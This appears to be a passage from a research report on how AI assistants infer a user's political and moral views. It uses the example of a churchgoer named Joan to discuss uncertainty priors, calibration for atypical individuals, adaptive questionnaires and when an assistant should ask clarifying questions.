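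## Do stated uncertainty and wide priors protect individuals?

The assistant tailored its summaries to the wrong view because it treated its guess about Joan as settled. It could track its uncertainty instead, but whether that helps her depends on what that uncertainty covers.

### What a prior has to leave open

VISTA and the Smartvote map both allow for uncertainty about a person's general position. That isn't enough to protect Joan, because her view on immigration differs from the one her general position implies.

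Suppose we measure views on immigration in standard deviations from the item mean, with positive numbers meaning a preference for less immigration. Joan's view is −1. Traditionalism has a weight of 0.4 in predicting this view, and her answers about church and abortion put her traditionalism at 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best guess for her view is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. If the system accounts only for uncertainty about her traditionalism, the guess has a standard deviation of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the 95% interval for her view runs from 0.2 to 1.0.

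A wide prior also gives each issue its own deviation. With a weight of 0.4, traditionalism explains 16% of the variation in views on immigration, so the deviations have a variance of 0.84. Her uncertain position adds 0.04, for a total variance of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.94.

| What the system is unsure about | 95% range for Joan's view | Chance that she wants more immigration than average |
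|---|---|---|
| Her position, before any answers | −0.8 to 0.8 | 50% |
| Her position, after two answers | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Her position and her deviation on this issue, after two answers | −1.2 to 2.4 | 26% |

Only the last range includes her real view of −1. If a system allows for uncertainty only about her position, its range excludes that view even before she answers any questions, and asking her about other subjects makes this worse. If the system learned her position exactly, its range would shrink to the single value 0.6, while the last range would hardly change.

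The deviations can be wider on some issues than on others. In the American data that Lauderdale and colleagues analysed, people's general positions predicted their views on Medicare much better than their views on immigration. Researchers can estimate the right width from surveys that ask the same questions twice, which is how Ahn and colleagues separated the person-by-item signal from noise.

A wide prior makes guesses about typical people vaguer. Of 100 people who look like Joan on paper, about 74 want less immigration than average. With the narrow prior, the system is almost certain that all 100 do, so it spares those 74 a question but misjudges the other 26. With the wide prior, it gives each person a 74% chance, and if it won't write a letter on that basis, it has to ask all 100. A prior can also be too wide. If the system's standard deviation were 3 instead of 0.94, the 74% would fall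 to 58%, and the system would be ignoring most of what Joan's answers reveal.

### Acting only where the completions agree

A system with a wide prior can keep many plausible profiles of Joan instead of one. To build each profile, it draws a position from the plausible range, draws a separate deviation for each issue and works out her answers. If it repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, Joan would want less immigration than average in about 740 of the profiles and more in about 260. Multiple imputation uses the same kind of draws to study populations.

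How much agreement the system should require depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the share of completions that support an action, L the harm if the action is wrong and c the trouble of asking her. Acting is better than asking if (1 − p)L is less than c, which means that

p > 1 − c/L.

If sending the wrong letter is as bad as asking Joan 100 needless questions, the assistant should send one without asking her first only when more than 99% of the completions support it. If putting the wrong news story first is as bad as asking three needless questions, 67% support is enough. The assistant could therefore use its 74% guess to order Joan's news, but not to write to her senator.

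A letter that an AI system writes for Joan may rely on several guesses about her opinions. The system should therefore count the completions, or full sets of values inferred from her answers, in which all of those guesses hold together. If each of three independent guesses holds in 90% of completions, all three hold in only about 73%. Completions that differ on what Joan thinks can still support the same action. For example, if she asks when the vote on a bill is, they all lead to the same reply.

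Where they don't agree, the profile should say "unknown" and contain no guess. The assistant then has to follow that label. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten language models correctly chose to act, ask or refuse in 156 scenarios involving emails, files and purchases. Every model asked less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. But the models followed explicit rules almost perfectly, so a rule such as "never state a view marked unknown" is probably safer than relying on the assistant to recognize when it should check.

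### Certainty estimates on Smartvote

Bachmann and colleagues tested a system of this kind. The 76% of Smartvote users who leave questions unanswered get a list of recommended candidates without knowing how much the list might have changed if they had answered the rest.

The method uses the two-dimensional map described earlier, which Bachmann and colleagues built from the answers of 1,029 candidates in the canton of Zurich. It divides the map into a grid of 200 by 200 points and calculates how well each point fits the answers a voter has given so far, with a prior that keeps the voter's estimated position from drifting off the edge. It then samples up to 1,000 positions, choosing more likely ones more often. For each position, it predicts the voter's remaining answers and lists the 36 candidates closest to the completed questionnaire. The estimated certainty is the average overlap between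 these lists and the list based only on the voter's answers so far. If 18 of the 36 names match on average, the certainty is 50%.

Bachmann and colleagues checked the estimates by replaying the answers of 1,122 real voters, chosen to resemble the canton's electorate, and comparing each estimate with the overlap between the early list and the final one. With 1,000 samples, the estimate was off by 6.3 percentage points on average. The average error was 7.3 points when the system used only the most likely position, and 10.2 points when certainty rose in even steps, like an ordinary progress bar. The first ten samples gave most of the improvement, reducing the error to 6.5 points.

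The system can also show a candidate early if they appear in enough of the sampled lists, and a threshold of 70% worked best. Without such a filter, nearly all of the 36 names on a voter's first list were wrong.

Bachmann and colleagues then ran an experiment with 130 people from Zurich, 27 of whom they excluded, mostly for misunderstanding the instructions or taking an implausible amount of time. Participants had to answer at least 20 of the 75 questions and could stop at any point after that.

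| What participants saw | Questions answered, on average |
|---|---|
| An inflated certainty estimate | 49 |
| No certainty estimate | 56 |
| The real certainty estimate | 63 |
| Likely candidates, with percentages | 65 |
| Likely candidates, names only | 68 |

People who saw the inflated estimate stopped significantly earlier than those who saw the real one or either preview of candidates. The groups had only about 20 people each, and of the differences from the group that saw no estimate, Bachmann and colleagues report only the one for the names-only preview as significant. (That group was also more interested in politics, which the analysis adjusted for.)

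People shown the inflated estimate stopped when their screens showed 77% on average, while the algorithm's own estimate was 58%. They rated their display no less accurate than the other groups rated theirs, and participants generally said the displays hadn't influenced when they stopped. Overconfidence can therefore lead people to stop before giving the answers that would have corrected the system, and they may not notice. People also found the preview easier to understand without percentages, although that version included more candidates who later dropped off the list.

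This sampling doesn't cover deviations on single issues. It varies a voter's position on the map and then predicts every remaining answer from that position, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The immigration question from the first example has a weight of −0.8 and a constant of 0.2. If the sampled positions put Joan between 1 and 3 on the liberal–conservative axis, her predicted answers run from 0.35 down to 0.10. She would answer "yes", but none of these predictions is close to that, however many positions the system samples.

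For Smartvote this may not matter much. It asks 75 questions, and a voter's deviations on different issues will partly cancel out when the system compares whole questionnaires. Joan's letter depends on a single question, so nothing cancels out. Even on Smartvote, the estimates were less accurate for some voters. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that these voters may have had an atypical pattern of answers, given mostly neutral answers, or had many similar candidates nearby.

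### Giving each persona its own deviations

Bang and colleagues add deviations on single issues, though for simulated populations rather than real users. They had found that language models' answers were too consistent, and they wanted to reduce that consistency without making the answers erratic.

The usual remedies do make them erratic. One is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely answers more often. Others are to remind the model that people hold mixed views, or to give each persona a backstory. With Qwen, in the survey about climate and taxes, personas treated in these ways had only 33% to 59% of people's test-retest reliability. Real respondents moved to the other side of the scale on 8.1% of answers within ten days. The treated personas did so on 15% to 18%. A simulated Joan might want more immigration on Monday and less on Thursday, which is a poor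 way to represent someone with a settled but unusual view. (Gemma's answers were steadier, and most of the same remedies left its reliability near the human level.)

Bang and colleagues' alternative starts with the same demographics and party as before, then randomly assigns each persona a level of interest in politics, ratings of six values such as tradition and security, and a deviation on each issue. The prompt describes the deviations in sentences. For example, a liberal Democrat might have views on taxes that are "noticeably more conservative" than those of people with similar politics. Personas with a strong interest in politics have no deviations, while those with little interest have them on about four issues in five. The method then sharpens each persona's answer probabilities so that the persona answers consistently, and adjusts the answers to match published totals for the population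 and for each party.

With Qwen, these personas reached 95% of human reliability on the same survey, and their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.10 times as strongly correlated as people's. To compare methods fairly, Bang and colleagues set each one to 90% of human reliability where it could reach that level, then measured how far its pattern of correlations was from the human pattern. Their method had the smallest error in all six combinations of two models and three surveys, though in one combination the lead could be due to chance.

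Two of their checks support giving each issue its own deviation. In the first, each persona got a single ideology score, drawn at random around its party's average. At 90% of human reliability, Qwen's error was 2.30 with these scores and 1.65 with the full method, while two samples of real people differed by 1.10. So varying only people's general position wasn't enough. In the second, the prompts stated deviations on only three of the five issues. Correlations involving the other two issues stayed at 1.53 times the human level, compared with 1.55 for personas with no deviations. Telling an assistant that Joan thinks independently about taxes would probably do little to improve its guess about her views on immigration.

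The remedy worked less well with GPT-6.1-Sol, which applied a stated deviation to every question on an issue and so made related answers too similar. The remedy also assumes that people with little interest in politics have stable opinions that depart from their party's, but Freeder and colleagues found that many such opinions are unstable. Bang and colleagues point out that independents in their data answered at least as consistently as strong partisans. This gives the assumption some support, but independents aren't always uninterested in politics.

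A more basic problem for Joan is that Bang and colleagues draw the deviations at random, without looking at anyone's answers. They say their method matches populations and "not individual respondents". With the probabilities they use, about one draw in ten would make Joan noticeably more liberal on immigration than people who share her politics. The same would happen to one in ten of the women at her church who want tighter limits. The draws would make the population look more realistic but add no information about Joan.

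As with multiple imputation, a single draw would usually be further from Joan's real views than the best guess would be. The draws could help her if the assistant kept hundreds of them and noticed that they disagreed about immigration. This would combine Bang and colleagues' deviations with Bachmann and colleagues' test for agreement. Neither group tried that combination on individuals.

### Can a language model say how sure it is?

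Asking a language model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree is a poor way to measure uncertainty about a person, though it takes less work than building a statistical model for every issue. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 personas, in separate conversations. All three answers were identical in 57.9% of cases. The variation between repeated answers was only 12% as large as the part of the variation among people that the persona didn't explain. Three matching answers about Joan's view on immigration would mostly show that the model answers consistently for people of her type.

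The developer could instead ask the model for a probability. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) proposed an early version of this, in which a model predicting a persona's preferences also states how certain it is, on the theory that it can partly detect when a description contains too little information. Later tests have been discouraging. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng had four models give a probability for each answer to questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The models received only a person's demographics, which for Americans included party and political views. They gave the person's real answer a lower probability than a simple table of how people with those demographics usually answer. They also relied far too heavily on group membership. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence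 in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers.

The 14 probability models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested on Lithuanian employees were also poorly calibrated. However, they ranked the employees about as well as a regression trained on 163 other people, and they did worse than the baseline mainly because their average forecasts were wrong. A company with real answers from some of its users could correct those averages, which might make the probabilities more useful.

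Chan and colleagues' survey system, which filled in an answer only when it gave that answer a probability of at least 75%, was almost certainly overconfident. If those probabilities had been accurate, fewer than a quarter of the filled-in answers would have been wrong. Since the average error across all of them was 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, the wrong ones would have had to be off by nearly four points or more on average. Errors that large are unlikely to be typical, so probably well over a quarter of the answers were wrong.

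### Calibration for unusual people

Because a system can be calibrated on average but not for a minority, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once. In simplified form, for every group S on a list and every probability v that the system gives,

|share of those in S with forecast v for whom the guess is true − v| ≤ α,

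where α is a small permitted error. Suppose that 21% of churchgoers who oppose abortion want more immigration, but that 50% of the union members among them do. A system that gives all of them a 21% chance is calibrated for the churchgoers as a whole. Multicalibration would make it raise the figure for union members, including Joan, as long as their group is on the list and she has told the system that she belongs to a union.

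*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes this standard as a strong protection against "algorithmic stereotyping", but as practically infeasible for questions with more than a few possible answers. Part of the difficulty is that checking each possible forecast requires enough people in every group. If probabilities come in steps of 10%, a yes-or-no question has 11 possible forecasts, and a question with five possible answers has 1,001. A weaker standard, multiaccuracy, requires only that a group's average forecast match its average outcome.

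An auditor can still look for the worst failures. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) proposes a score that measures miscalibration in every group the auditor lists, allows for noise in small groups and reports the largest value instead of the average. For value profiles, the list could include groups whose known answers rarely occur together. To check the width of the prior, the auditor could also adapt Kumagae and Kaneko's coverage gap and measure how far each person's real answers are from the nearest completion the system made for that person.

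*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that a system that leaves doubtful answers blank can become more accurate overall while some groups fall further behind. Suppose a system makes 20 guesses about each user and gets 16 right for a typical user and 9 for someone like Joan. It then keeps only its 12 most confident guesses about each of them, and 11 are right for the typical user and 5 for Joan. The typical user's accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, while Joan's falls from 45% to 42%. This can happen because the system is most confident about the opinions most closely tied to a person's type, and Joan differs from her type on those opinions.

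When a person's known answers already look unusual, the system's predictions about them are rightly less certain, so it leaves more blanks and asks more questions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) similarly argues that in AI-assisted decisions, uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so withholding uncertain predictions leaves some people with help and others with none. For a value profile, a few more questions are probably better than a confident mistake, but the extra work falls on the people whose values the system is least able to predict.

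*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) treats small groups consistently with the larger groups they belong to, to avoid penalising them, and withholds a prediction only when the data rule out every definite one. This may suit decisions where small groups are harmed by getting no answer. In a value profile, it could bring back the stereotype, because a small group of churchgoing trade unionists might get the same guess as churchgoers in general.

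A stronger promise would be that the system is reliable for each individual. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single guess, can guarantee that the set contains the real answer for, say, 90% of people, without assuming that opinions follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. But the 90% is again only an average over people. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that exact guarantees for a given individual are impossible without assumptions about the distribution, and explore guarantees between the average and the individual.

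When records are detailed enough, no two people have the same one. The data then contain nobody else with Joan's record, so they can't rule out that someone with exactly that record would answer differently from everyone with similar records. The consequence, which *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates, is that any method that keeps the strict promise must give a trivial set of answers. On immigration, that would mean listing every option from "far less" to "far more".

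Joan's record has only two yes-or-no answers, so many people share it. A system could be calibrated for those people as a group, though not for her in particular.

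## Which further questions reveal the most about an individual?

The assistant can't tell from Joan's answers about church and abortion what she thinks about immigration, but it could ask her. It can't ask about everything, so it has to choose which questions are worth her time. Most research on this choice looks for questions whose answers help predict many other answers. Such questions quickly show what type of person she is, but they can miss the issues on which she differs from others of that type.

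### Choosing the next question

An adaptive questionnaire uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. A typical one repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the person's position from the known answers.
2. Use that position to predict the answer to every unasked question.
3. For each unasked question, take each possible answer in turn, update the position, and calculate how uncertain the other predictions would then be. Average the results, giving more weight to likelier answers.
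4. Ask the question that would leave the least uncertainty, then start again with the new answer.

The invented population of traditional and secular types shows how step 3 works. A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a "yes". It is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. Before Joan has answered anything, asking about abortion would reduce the total uncertainty about the other two answers by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.12 for church attendance and 0.11 for immigration. The system therefore starts with abortion, the question on which the two types differ most.

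Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein (2024), in *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications*, used data from the 2019 Swiss election to test nine ways of ordering Smartvote's 75 questions. They counted how many of the 32 candidates recommended to a user early on would still be recommended after all 75 answers. Smartvote's short version, which asks everyone the same 31 questions, got only about 40% of its recommendations right by this measure. The procedure above got 74% right after 31 questions and matched the short version's accuracy after nine.

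Part of that gain came from filling in unanswered questions, which Smartvote ignored when it compared voters with candidates. This alone raised the short version's accuracy from 40% to 47%, and better-chosen questions added the other 27 points. However, the 290 test users were themselves candidates, whose opinions are easier to predict from a few answers than voters' are.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method on 38 questions from a 2016 US election survey with 64,600 respondents. Their algorithm needed about half as many questions as random ordering to predict the remaining answers equally well. It first asked whether to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health care law, and then focused on immigration, abortion and the environment.

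Informative questions can also lead people to skip them or drop out. When Zhang and colleagues tried their method on about 12,600 Facebook users, with questions about Facebook itself, more people dropped out than when the questions came in a random order or one designed by an expert. Three of the algorithm's first four questions were among the five that people skipped most. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying a question's expected information by the chance that the person will answer it. A question with expected information of 1.0 that 60% of people answer would then rank below one with 0.8 that 90% answer.

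A system also has to decide when to stop asking questions. Xu and colleagues' VISTA stops once the best remaining question is worth less than a set fraction of the first. On American and British answers to the World Values Survey, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and kept 94% of the improvement in accuracy that a person's full set of answers gave. That improvement was modest, though, and in a related test the full set raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.9%. The 94% is therefore a share of what the model can learn about a person, which may be much less than there is to know.

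### Starting without any real answers

All these methods need other people's answers to work out which questions are informative. Smartvote gets them from candidates, but a company with a new questionnaire has none. Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues (2025) tried using simulated answers instead in *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4*. They had GPT-4 answer Smartvote's questions 50 times as a member of each of eight Swiss parties, then mixed the parties' answers to imitate voters, whose views are more spread out.

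In a test on the answers of real voters from Zurich, a system that started with simulated data gave its first users recommendations that were 43% accurate after 30 questions each, compared with 25% for a system that started with no data. The second system caught up after 485 users. Even after 1,000 users, its accuracy was about 43%, far below the 74% that the 2024 study found for candidates. The two studies used different elections and selection rules, but part of the gap is probably because voters are harder to predict than candidates.

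For six of the eight parties, GPT-4's simulated answers were closer to the party's average position than a typical real candidate's were, and they varied little even at the highest temperature setting. The system recommended candidates who were too moderate. With five questions per user, this bias was worse when the system started from GPT-4's unmixed answers than when it started from nothing, but with 45 questions the bias was smaller.

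Real answers can gradually replace the simulated ones, but the early data may continue to affect the results because they influence which questions the system asks, and so which real answers it collects. Bachmann and colleagues warn that biased early data could lead the system to choose questions that reinforce the bias. If the simulated churchgoers all wanted less immigration, for instance, the system might rate a question about immigration as uninformative for real churchgoers and never collect the answers that would correct the error.

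### What these questions miss

In the two-type population, the system assigns a 98% probability that Joan is traditional, given her answers about church and abortion. If she then said she wanted more immigration, that probability would fall only to 94%. Her answer would correct one entry in the profile and leave the rest almost unchanged. A rule that chooses questions by how much they reveal about her type would give the immigration question very little value, even though it is the question that would stop the assistant from writing the wrong letter.

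The same problem arises when the system places her on a scale. Suppose traditionalism has a weight of 0.8 in views on school prayer and 0.4 in views on immigration, with everything measured in standard deviations. Asking about school prayer reduces the variance of the system's estimate of Joan's traditionalism from 1 to 0.36, while asking about immigration reduces it only to 0.84. The system therefore asks about school prayer, which leaves 90% of its uncertainty about her view on immigration, because most of the variation in views on immigration doesn't depend on traditionalism.

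A person's position on the map leaves out most of what distinguishes them from others nearby. In their 2024 comparison, Bachmann and colleagues noticed that a rule aimed only at locating people on the map tended to ignore "noisy questions". They also report that matching people to candidates by position alone was just 16% accurate, even with all 75 answers.

A system could instead ask the question whose answer it can predict with the least confidence, which works better. Bachmann told von Däniken that a question with a 90% chance of a "yes" does little to clarify someone's position. That is sensible for most people. For example, someone who rejects Switzerland's existing agreements with the European Union is very unlikely to want to join it. But the system's largest errors are confident predictions that turn out to be wrong, so it is least likely to ask Joan about the issues where its guesses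 are furthest from her views.

Adding dimensions helps predict unusual combinations of views, at least the more common ones. The main dimension in Zhang and colleagues' survey was partisanship, but another linked support for greener policies with support for abortion restrictions and opposition to gay marriage. Their algorithm asked several questions about abortion and the environment partly to identify people with this combination. It also asked about immigration early, so Joan would have had a chance to correct the guess about her views on immigration. It asked about crime late, so a short version would probably have had to guess her views on punishment. Going from four dimensions to eight didn't improve the predictions. Zhang and colleagues advise directly asking the questions that remain hard to predict if the answers matter.

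### Asking where she differs

The person often knows which issues a system is likely to get wrong. Smartvote already lets voters give extra weight to questions that are particularly important to them, according to its *Voting recommendation* page. An assistant could ask Joan which issues matter most to her and use its remaining questions on those. She would mind errors on them more, and her opinions on them are probably more settled. But caring about an issue doesn't make her view on it unusual, so the assistant may still use several questions to confirm guesses that were already correct.

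A more direct question would be, "On which of these issues do you disagree with most people who share your other views?" Suppose Joan disagrees with such people on four of twenty issues. A question about one random issue would have a one in five chance of finding a disagreement. Asking her to name her disagreements would find two, even if she thought of only half.

To say where she disagrees with her own side, Joan has to know what people like her usually think. Freeder and colleagues found that many people don't know where the parties stand, and Joan may not feel that she has a side at all. "What do you see differently from most people at your church?" might be easier to answer. The system also shouldn't assume it guessed right on every issue she leaves out, because she may just not have thought of it. Nobody appears to have compared questions like these with an adaptive questionnaire.

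### When is a question worth asking?

A system can also choose questions by how much harm a mistake would do. Under the threshold described earlier for acting without asking, the system asks when the probability of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do is greater than the burden of asking.

Suppose the guess about immigration has a 25% chance of being wrong, and taking up Joan's time and patience with a question counts as 1 unit of harm. If the guess would go into a letter to her senator, where an error would do 10 units of harm, the expected harm from guessing is 2.5 units, so the assistant should ask. If the guess only affects a list of suggested articles, where an error would do 3 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.75 units, so the assistant should go ahead without asking. Asking and guessing are equally good when an error would do 4 units of harm.

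This simple version assumes that Joan's answer removes all doubt. If she might misread the question, leaving a 10% chance of error, asking before the letter saves 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, which is still worth it. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general rule, in which a question's value is the expected result of acting on the answer minus the expected result of acting now. The assistant subtracts the burden of asking, picks the question with the highest net value, and acts without asking if no question has a positive one. A question has no value if no answer would change what the assistant does, however much the answer would reveal about Joan.

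*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this idea back to Eric Horvitz's principles for interactive software, which recommend using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while taking into account the burden of asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes a similar account of when people ask for clarification, in which uncertainty matters most when mistakes would have serious consequences.

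In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule on language models that planned household tasks for simulated users. The rule did better than always asking. With it, the models' plans satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and the models needed about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned one.

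Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that asking is often unnecessary when users can easily correct a mistake afterwards. Whether that applies to Joan depends on how many mistakes she notices. Suppose correcting a draft letter counts as a loss of 2 and sending a wrong one as a loss of 10. If she catches 95% of errors, guessing has an expected loss of 0.25 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10) = 0.6, so the assistant shouldn't ask. If she catches only 22%, the rate at which Hall and colleagues' participants corrected altered answers, the expected loss is about 2.1, so it should ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated users were language models instructed on what they wanted, so they probably caught more errors than someone skimming a draft would.

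### Asking just before a decision

When Joan signs up, the assistant can't predict what she will use it for, so it can't tell which errors would be serious. If it waits until she asks for the letter, her request shows that immigration is relevant, and the assistant can ask about the particular bill. It also never has to ask about issues that don't come up.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites a finding by Gulati and colleagues that the value of a clarification depends on what information is missing and how far the task has progressed. Joan's answer is more useful before the assistant drafts the letter than afterwards. If she is busy, the assistant can work on other tasks while it waits.

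An assistant that waits for a big decision before asking can go wrong when one guess affects many small decisions. Suppose a wrong guess about immigration would slant 50 news summaries, and each slanted summary would do Joan 0.1 of harm. The expected loss on any one summary is 0.025, too little to justify a question. Over all 50 it is 1.25, which is more than the burden of asking once. The assistant should therefore count every use it expects to make of an answer when deciding whether to ask.

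### When the system is too sure of itself

The rule only works if the system estimates the chance of error accurately. Suppose an error would cause a loss of 10, and the system puts the chance of error at 5% when it is really 25%. It calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and sends the letter without asking, although the real expected loss is 2.5. If an error would cause a loss of 100, the system would ask anyway, because even its low estimate would give an expected loss of 5, which is above the threshold of 1. Overconfidence therefore changes the decision mainly when the stakes are moderate, and someone like Joan is most at risk because she is more likely than average to be misjudged.

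A system that doesn't ask a question never gets the answer that would expose its overconfidence. Asking a few questions at random would help reveal this. Zhang and colleagues tried choosing 5% of questions at random and found no improvement, but their simulation assumed the question weights were known. They recommend asking some questions at random when the weights are uncertain.

Xu and colleagues suggest asking more questions of people whose answers fit the model poorly, but they haven't tested this. Some models wouldn't support this approach. In the simpler version of Zhang and colleagues' method, the system's uncertainty falls by the same amount whatever the person answers, so a surprising reply from Joan wouldn't leave the system less certain than an expected one would. Joan's answers about church and abortion also fit the model well, so the system would have to ask about something else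 to detect anything unusual.

Better reasoning may not solve the problem either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer clarifying questions the more they reasoned. A person who sees an inflated certainty figure may also stop answering early, as Bachmann and colleagues' participants did.

### Open-ended questions

Fixed questions are quick to answer and easy to compare across people, but they only cover what their writers thought to ask. Open-ended questions probably add different information, since Park and colleagues' predictions improved when they combined interviews with survey answers. An interviewer can also follow up on what someone says.

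*Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys* proposes a way to train a language model to ask better questions. A developer would take a large set of answers to personality tests, search for the sequence of questions that most quickly distinguishes each respondent from all the others, and train the model on those sequences. This would favour questions to which a person gives a rare answer, an advantage for people like Joan. But an answer can help identify someone, as her shoe size might, without revealing anything about her values.

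The proposal then turns to free-form questions. No dataset contains people's answers to every question a model might invent, so simulated people would supply them. If the simulated people were as consistent as the personas in the studies of constraint, the model might learn that asking a churchgoer about immigration reveals nothing new.

Open questions can also reveal a person's reasons, which multiple-choice answers leave out. If Joan explained that she opposes abortion because the state should never permit killing, her reason would correct the guess about the death penalty and help predict her answer to a question nobody had thought to include, such as one on assisted suicide. It still wouldn't show that she wants more immigration, so the assistant would have to ask about that before it wrote to her senator.
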